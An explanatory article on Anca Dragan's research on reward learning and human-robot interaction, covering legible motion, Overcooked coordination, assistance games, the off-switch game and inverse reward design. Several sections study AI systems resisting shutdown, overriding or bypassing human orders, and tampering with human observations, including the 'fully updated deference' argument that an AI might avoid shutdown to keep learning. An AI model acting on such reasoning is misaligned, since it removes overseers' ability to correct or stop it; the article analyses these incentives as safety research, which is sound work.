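# Anca Dragan on reward learning, human-AI interaction and AI safety at Google DeepMind

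## Dragan's starting point: machines that work around people

Anca Dragan is a roboticist who studies how machines can act well around people and do what those people want. She grew up in Romania, where she competed in mathematics olympiads, then studied in Germany and took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Anca Dragan*, she recalled that it was the only place that admitted her. Her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), was about robot movements that people can interpret. She then joined the University of California, Berkeley, where she founded the InterACT lab and worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. A ride in a Google self-driving car in 2014 got her interested in autonomous driving, and she later consulted for Waymo, which grew out of Google's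 car project. Since 2024 she has led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Anca Dragan*, also lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley.

In July 2025, Dragan gave an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in which she connected all of this work. Whether the job was a robot arm's path, a self-driving car's behaviour or Google's Gemini model, the daily work was raising or lowering some number, but she cared more about which number it should be. As she put it in *What to optimize for*, "what to optimize was the deeper and harder question than how to optimize". She dates the intuition to graduate school. She is describing it in hindsight, but her early experiments largely support her account. The mathematics of moving the arm worked, and the trouble came from not knowing what movements the people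 watching considered sensible.

### A robot arm and two cups

A robot arm sits at a table with a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right. Roboticists describe its situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has states (where the joints and the cups are), actions (small movements of the joints), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or course of action. For example, a reward function could give the arm ten points for closing its hand around the blue cup and subtract a little for every centimetre it travels. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In Dragan's question, the "what" is the reward function and the "how" is finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

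When a person does the reaching and the robot's cameras record it, inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The simplest version assumes that the person acts perfectly, but people make mistakes. A softer assumption, Boltzmann rationality, treats better actions as exponentially more likely but worse ones as still possible, so someone whose hand drifts a little to the left may still be after the blue cup. This assumption also fails on hard tasks. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dragan gave the example of people steering a simulated lunar lander, who fly so badly that random noise no longer explains what they do. Her group had more success assuming that these pilots knew where they wanted to go but misunderstood the physics. The program could then estimate the pilot's understanding of the physics, infer the intended destination,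 and fly there under the real physics.

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people want, and the cup example shows why it is more than an engineering problem. The owner of the blue cup may also care about the tea inside it and how close the arm comes to her face, and the programmer who wrote the ten-point rule never met her. In the same interview, Dragan said that two things change when a robot leaves the laboratory: other people act in the same space, and the preferences that count are the end user's. Her early work was mostly about the first change, while the second is taken up in her later work on assistance games, where only the human knows the reward, and on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

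### Motion that people can read

A person watching the arm reach for the blue cup can make two kinds of inference, as Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) pointed out in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Someone who already knows the goal expects a certain movement, and motion that matches this expectation is predictable. Someone who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the movement, and motion that lets them do so quickly and confidently is legible. Predictable motion may not be legible, although roboticists had tended to assume it was. Similarly, a diary scrawled in its owner's usual handwriting looks the way her friends would expect, but they may not be able to read it.

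Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. Write $\xi$ for a trajectory, $S$ for its start, $G$ for a goal, and $C[\xi]$ for the cost that the watcher expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The most predictable trajectory is the cheapest one that reaches the goal:

$$\xi_{\text{predictable}} = \arg\min_{\xi:\,S \to G} C[\xi], \qquad \text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

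For legibility, the watcher has seen only the stretch from $S$ to the hand's current position $Q$. Bayes' rule, together with the assumption that costlier paths are exponentially less likely, gives the probability of each goal:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\; P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is whatever the watcher believed beforehand. The fraction compares the cost of reaching a cup by way of the path seen so far with the cost of going straight there from the start. The smaller the detour, the likelier the cup. A trajectory's legibility is then the probability of the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the movement, with more weight on the early part:

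$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}, \qquad \text{for instance } f(t) = T - t$$

where $T$ is the duration of the movement.

A small calculation shows how raising one score can lower the other. The hand starts at the bottom of a grid, and the cups are four squares ahead, red one square to the left and blue one square to the right. Cost is path length in squares, and both cups are equally likely at first. If the hand heads straight for the blue cup, then at the halfway point it is 2.06 squares from blue and 2.5 from red, and the formula gives blue a probability of 0.61. If the hand first moves to a point two squares up and directly below the blue cup, the distances are 2 and 2.83, and the probability rises to 0.70. This path makes the goal clearer, but it is about 3 per cent longer than the straight one, so someone who knew the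 goal would expect it less, and its predictability score is about a tenth lower.

Animators call this exaggeration, and the optimisation produced it without anyone coding it in. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in some layouts the legibility score keeps rising as the path swings wider, long after a real person would have concluded that the robot was broken. They therefore allowed only trajectories with a cost $C[\xi]$ below some limit $\beta$.

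To test the distinction, they recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. One set of participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The theoretically predictable path scored an average of 0.8 points higher than the legible path. Another set did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it, earning more for an early correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable path 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of path accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in the answers.

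The predictability result did not hold for HERB, because viewers found the "legible" reach at least as expected as the straight one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they thought HERB would do, each gave a different answer and a different reason. One thought the hand was too big and would knock the other object over, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The formulas need the cost function $C$ that the observer has in mind, and each observer seems to have a different one for an unfamiliar machine. I think this is more than a minor calibration problem, since everything else in the theory is computed from $C$.

 

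A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, tested the cap. Letting the dot's path bend away from the straight line made it clearly more legible up to $\beta = 40$, but further bending did not improve legibility. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, viewers of the widest swing ($\beta = 320$) were less confident about the goal and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

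Videos don't show whether any of this helps someone working next to a robot. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real one. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which cup it was going for and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one in 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups stood far apart, the type of motion made no difference, as the theory implies. Total task time did not differ significantly, partly because some participants guessed correctly and then glanced back at the arm to make sure. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the predictable motion, apparently because a movement that was easy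 to work with felt, afterwards, like what they had expected.

Recent papers still use the distinction. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later experiments in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) lists extensions to teams of robots and to observer models learned from data. Learning the observer model is the more important extension, given what happened with HERB.

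### Why the robot needs a model of the person

Legibility concerns what people infer about the robot, but the robot also has to anticipate what people will do, and they react to its actions. Dragan's example on the podcast was a car trying to merge onto a busy motorway. If its software treats the other cars' paths as fixed, the car finds no gap and waits forever, even though another driver might slow down to let it in if it inched forward.

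Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, including Dragan, built this reaction into the planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), modelling the human driver as someone who maximises their own reward function in response to the car's moves. The car merged ahead of a human driver because the planner predicted they would brake, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get the human to go first. Nobody had programmed either move, and a user study suggested that such moves did change what people did.

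Three years later Dragan was the last of seven authors on a study of what happens when a program has no model of the person. The strongest game-playing programs of the time had learned by playing against copies of themselves, called self-play, and they beat human experts at Go and StarCraft without having trained on games against people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that this success depended on the games being competitive. In their example of a competitive game, a program plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative version, the program assumes a perfect partner and aims for 8 points. The human again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

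Carroll and colleagues ran their test in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it, and each soup earns the pair 20 points. The five kitchen layouts ranged from a cramped room where the cooks bump into each other to a divided one where neither can finish a dish alone. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of humans in each kitchen and used half of the data to train a simple model that imitated the human players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) with this model as its partner, and compared it with agents trained by self-play or within a small population of other agents.

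Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until they gave way.

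The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest. Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, some because they were broken off and many because participants mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games put back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). Relying on a poor human model could also seriously hurt performance. In simulation, a planning program that relied on the imitator got stuck in loops when its actual partner behaved differently. Carroll and colleagues also suggested that the imitator may have helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, in which case self-play across many different kitchens might work just as well.

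That guess turned out to be a good one. *Overcooked* became a standard test of whether an agent can cooperate with a partner it has never met, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use it for this purpose. They credit Natasha Jaques's group, to which some of them belong,

 and in particular work led by Jha, with showing that self-play can produce agents that cooperate with people, provided the training covers a wide range of kitchens. Zhang and colleagues then varied the partners as well. They trained a population of self-play agents across many generated kitchens, kept early and half-trained versions as weaker partners, and trained a new agent to work with all of them. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two of the original kitchens, which it had never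 seen in training. It earned the highest scores, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) points the same way: in a study with 40 people, practice with varied and imperfect simulated partners again helped agents coordinate with humans.

So the 2019 warning about self-play holds for an agent trained only with itself in a single kitchen, and the problem can be fixed without human data. Whether human data would still help is less clear, because none of the six agents that people played with in Zhang and colleagues' study was trained on a human model. The cooking game is also an easier test because both cooks know from the start that a soup is worth 20 points. The agent has to predict what its partner will do next, but doesn't have to work out what its partner wants.

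## Learning a person's goals and accepting being switched off

In most jobs outside a cooking game, a helper has to learn what the other person wants while working. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described this as a game between a human and a robot that share one reward function, which only the human knows. The game was first called CIRL, after the paper's title, but many researchers now call it an assistance game. Dragan wrote the paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all then at Berkeley.

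An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players. In state $s$ the human takes an action $a^H$, the robot takes an action $a^R$, and the reward is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta$ stands for whatever the robot doesn't know about the reward, such as how much the owner of the blue cup minds an arm near her face. At the start, chance picks $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both have the same objective, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

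$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Assistance games avoid two problems with inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning, infers her reward function and adopts it would end up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the human's reward, so it makes the coffee for her. The second is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if alone, whereas someone who wants a robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014) also hid the goal from the assistant, but it treated the human as part of the environment, so it couldn't represent her incentive to teach.

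### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors used a small example to show that a good teacher sometimes does the task slightly worse. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot starts by considering every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

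Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, a very slight preference for staples. If the human chooses the best option for her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to choose this way learns that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. They are worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 points on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

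The mixed choice gives a total of 51 whatever $\theta$ is, while two staples give $92(1-\theta)$. Teaching therefore gives a higher total when $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expects the human to teach like this still responds the same way, so neither has a reason to change. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, though, the gain is only about 0.27 points on a total of 69. The example proves that acting well can be the wrong way to teach, but not that the loss is usually large.

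Simulations on a grid with several rewarding areas gave stronger support. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A simulated teacher visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that had watched the teacher lost significantly less reward through mistaken goals. No people took part, so the simulations show what a person would gain by teaching, but not whether people do teach this way.

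*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) helps explain why watching competent behaviour may not be enough to learn a person's goal. It analyses cases in which every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. A robot that assumes only that the person acts well can never be certain from such an action that she has the first goal, however reliable she is. If she knows how the robot interprets her actions, she may be able to choose a more informative one.

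### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed reward function has a reason to stop people switching it off, whatever the reward function is, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether a robot that is unsure of its reward would behave differently.

The robot is considering one action, worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, and produce $U$. It can switch itself off and produce 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The basic result needs several premises:

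- The robot's only objective is the human's reward, and it gets nothing extra from staying on.
- The robot doesn't know $U$, but it assigns the right probabilities to the possible values.
- The human knows $U$, and she allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative.
- Asking her costs nothing.
- Her decision is the robot's only further source of information about $U$.

Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human picks whichever of $U$ and 0 is larger, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. For every possible value of $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

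$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Waiting is therefore never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. This is an instance of the familiar result that free information can't hurt a decision-maker on average. Here the information is the human's decision whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is about to throw out a stack of documents (this example is not from the paper). With probability 0.8 they are rubbish and $U = +10$, and with probability 0.2 the owner needs them and $U = -20$. Throwing them out immediately has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If the robot waits, the owner lets it throw out rubbish but stops it if the documents are needed, so waiting has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The robot therefore gains 4 points on average by waiting and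 leaving the off switch alone.

A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting. If it knows the papers are rubbish, acting gives 10, and waiting gives 10 only if the owner is sure to agree. If it knows she needs them, it can switch itself off and get 0 without asking. So the robot has an incentive to defer only when it is uncertain of $U$ and confident that the human will choose well.

### Humans who make mistakes

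Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever case she faces. Waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.2 \times 20\,e \;=\; 8 - 12e$$

which falls below 4, the value of acting, once $e$ is above 1/3. At $e = 1/2$ her choice is a coin toss that tells the robot nothing about the papers, and waiting is worth 2, half the value of acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, under which people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They also gave an example where deference would be wrong, in which a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it then keeps asking and gets little done. In their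 simulations, this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again including Dragan, extended the analysis from a single decision to a series of orders. They proved that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better by inferring what she wants than by always obeying. Such a robot eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. The most useful robot therefore sometimes disobeys, and the worse her orders are, the more it can eventually gain by overriding them.

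That proof assumes the robot's model is correct, and the same paper shows what can happen when it isn't. Milli and colleagues describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a path or its distance from someone's face. If the robot's model has no feature for the face, an order to take a longer path around it looks like a mistake, and the robot may override the order. In their simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed blindly obedient ones, so a designer should include too many features rather than too few.

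They also proposed a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders even when it would have chosen otherwise, and checks how often it would have followed each order based only on its model and that one order. A well-specified robot of the type they studied should nearly always follow the order. If the robot would have followed fewer, it assumes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulation, this worked when features were missing from the model and reduced performance only slightly when none were.

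### A wrong model of the reward

That check misses some errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Because it sees the human choose "the action" every time, it predicts her perfectly and passes the check, then does harm indefinitely.

Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky path is worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has written $2 + 52\theta$ by mistake. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the safe path and switching off, so no order from the human can change its choice. In half of these cases, $\theta$ is 1 and the true result is −50. This happens one time in twenty, for an average loss of 2.5 points,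 which is larger than the game's highest possible score of 2.

The off-switch theorem still holds here, but its averages use the robot's own beliefs. In the example of the papers, a robot whose code turned the −20 into +20 would rate both outcomes as good and expect no gain from waiting. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes they haven't made this kind. I think this is the most serious objection to relying on the result for safety, because an ordinary bug is enough to cause the problem.

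Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. With hard-coded shutdown, the human in the example can order the safe path and stop the robot if it takes the risky one, which raises the average to 0.9. The remedy fails if the faulty robot can find a route where the button doesn't work, so the robot must also have no incentive to avoid or remove the module. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game.

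### Uncertainty that runs out

Even with a correct model, the robot has less reason to defer to its owner as it learns more. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, deferring is no longer worthwhile once the owner errs more than about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent before.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* takes this further. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Suppose an AI is unsure which of several reward functions is the true one, and its programmers try to switch it off. It could let them, because they know something it doesn't. It could also avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. If it is good at learning,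 it will expect the second option to work out better.

The papers' example shows that a small error rate is enough for this. If the owner errs one time in ten, waiting for her decision is worth 6.8 points. Investigating until the robot is sure, and then acting correctly, is worth 8 points minus any points lost by investigating. If that loss is less than 1.2 points, the robot does better to investigate than to ask her, provided that nobody can switch it off in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had themselves acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

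Making the AI believe that it can't learn people's goals by watching them doesn't help keep it willing to be switched off. It defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour reflects their goals, which also makes that behaviour worth studying. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the AI can average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed reward function.

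If the AI would eventually learn the true reward, its refusal to shut down does no harm by that standard, and Arbital accepts that a method guaranteed to get there would largely solve the problem. If it would learn a different reward, it resists exactly when people need to switch it off. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could correct its choice of colour but couldn't stop it making paperclips. This leads back to Carey's argument that uncertainty produces useful deference only if the true reward is among the possibilities the robot takes seriously. Before the learning ends, deference can still work if the machine has no easier way to learn than asking people.

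### Things only the machine knows

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and kept the others, including a perfectly rational human. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

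| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code, the average rises to 1.75, the best the pair can do without talking. The assistant therefore raises a rational user's expected payoff by sometimes bypassing her.

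If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues built cases in which a partial fix, such as giving the human more information or letting the assistant send one more message, makes the assistant defer less often under the best joint plan. They don't know how common such cases are in practice. They also point out that maximising the payoff isn't always desirable, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about.

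Their paper cites two further results that weaken the original premises. Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the main off-switch results require human feedback to carry no penalty. In the papers' example, waiting is still the better choice if the penalty for an interruption is less than 4 points, but not if it is more. Emmons and colleagues (2024), including Dragan, found that an assistant that sees more than the human can have an incentive to tamper with the human's observations.

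### Assistance games in Minecraft

All of these arguments concern games small enough to solve by hand. Larger games are hard because the robot has to plan while unsure of the goal and needs a realistic model of the person. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which Dragan co-wrote, cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Earlier studies had considered fewer than 20 possible goals.

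*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), with Dragan as last author, raised the number of possible goals to about $10^{400}$. In its version of the building game *Minecraft*, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the person builds. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

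A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from building.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by simulating future moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and AssistanceZero uses these predictions to simulate the results of its own actions. Training also requires a simulated human. Models that assumed nearly optimal players predicted real people badly, as in the *Overcooked* work. The best assistants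 were trained with a model that combined imitation of five real players with some planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others. One predicted the builder's next actions and carried them out when confident, much like code autocompletion. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. With the simulated human, the results were:

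| Assistant | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocompletion | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

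This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful scale, but weaker evidence that they beat current training methods. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't include a full RLHF system in the comparison because they judged that the method didn't fit the game. The experiment also didn't test the objections to the off-switch game. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the scoring rule was correct by design, so the assistant never faced a person whose goals its model couldn't represent.

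Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a written task, the assistant would have to work out the task through conversation, and another model would judge whether it had succeeded. An assistant that merely fooled the user would still get a low score. But the judge would rely on the written task, so the reward would also leave out anything the task's author forgot to mention.

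## Treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it. Dragan was the last of the five authors. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which she never thought about. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

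The central assumption is that designers tend to write proxy rewards that work well where they test them. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights Alice wrote down, $w^*$ for the weights of the true reward, and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts (steps on dirt, steps on grass and so on) of a robot that follows Alice's proxy in $\tilde M$. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

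where $\beta$ stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some candidate $w$ is the true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

The numerator is large if the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced in training scores well under $w$. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over every proxy she could have written. Dividing by it means that a candidate $w$ gains only if the results of Alice's proxy score higher under it than the results of the alternatives. A candidate under which all behaviour scores highly therefore gets no advantage.

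Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. One method uses a random sample of proxies. The other runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the training behaviour.

### Uncertainty and caution

As an example that is not from the paper, suppose that each step loses the robot 1 point, that crossing one lava cell saves four steps, and that the true weight on lava is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. Alice's training map had no lava, so all three weights fit her proxy equally well and the probabilities stay at one third, even if she gave lava a weight of 0. Compared with going round, crossing is worth −6, +4 or +14. A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava because the average is +4, even though it is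 correctly uncertain about the weight. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, since crossing could leave it 6 points worse off.

Averaging over candidate rewards cancels out the uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample many candidates and choose the path whose worst-case reward was highest. Since rewards are only meaningful relative to one another, the worst case needs a reference point. Of the reference points they tried, the typical behaviour from training worked best.

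Taking the cautious detour loses the robot 4 points if the strange cell is harmless and 14 if it is a pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) measures this loss by comparing the cautious planner's reward with the best achievable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer. In the example, a robot that could ask Alice about lava without losing points would cross in two cases out of three and average 6 points, compared with 4 for always crossing without asking and 0 for always going round.

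They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of the test map was lava. The baseline was a robot that optimised the proxy literally, and the measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four conditions:

- The robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had never had a reason to set its weight.
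- Two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.
- The robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers per cell, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then gave the labels values of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.

The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the baseline in the first two conditions, and the third gave similar results. In the fourth, every method did worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Because the robot planned with those labels, it had trouble recovering the uncertainty the classifier had hidden.

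No person wrote a reward function for these experiments, and the model assumes designers' errors are random rather than systematic. As in the off-switch game, the method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

### Other kinds of evidence

A written reward is only one of many things people do that reflect their goals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them all into one formula by treating each as a choice. The robot needs to know the set $C$ of things the person could have done and a "grounding" $\psi$ that translates each of them into robot behaviour. It then assumes Boltzmann rationality:

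$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two paths | The two paths |
| Demonstration | Any path | The path she showed and all the others |
| Correction | Any push on the arm | The planned path as each push would bend it |
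| Off switch | Pressing it or not | Stopping there and carrying on |
| Written reward | Any proxy | The training behaviour each proxy produces |

Suppose the robot arm is reaching for the blue cup and its owner presses the off switch as it nears her face (the numbers here are again not from the paper). Stopping is worth 0 points to her. Finishing the movement is worth 3 points if she doesn't mind the arm near her face and −2 if she does. The robot initially gives each case a probability of 50 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, she would press the switch 5 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent of the time in the second. One press therefore raises the probability that she minds from 50 to 95 per cent, and the robot can plan a wider path next time.

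Because all kinds of evidence have the same form, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also choose which kind to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. The type of feedback a person gives is also evidence, since someone who reaches for the off switch has chosen it over gently pushing the robot. But the robot has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warned that if its model of the person is wrong, it could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

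### What behaviour can't reveal

The inference from the off switch depends on $\beta$ being positive, which means the owner tends to choose what she prefers. If the robot assumed $\beta = -1, so that she tends to choose what she likes less, the probability that she minds would fall to 11 per cent after the same press. The robot can't determine from the press alone which assumption is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns her reward into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. This holds even for a robot that can predict everything she does, so watching her in more situations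 doesn't help.

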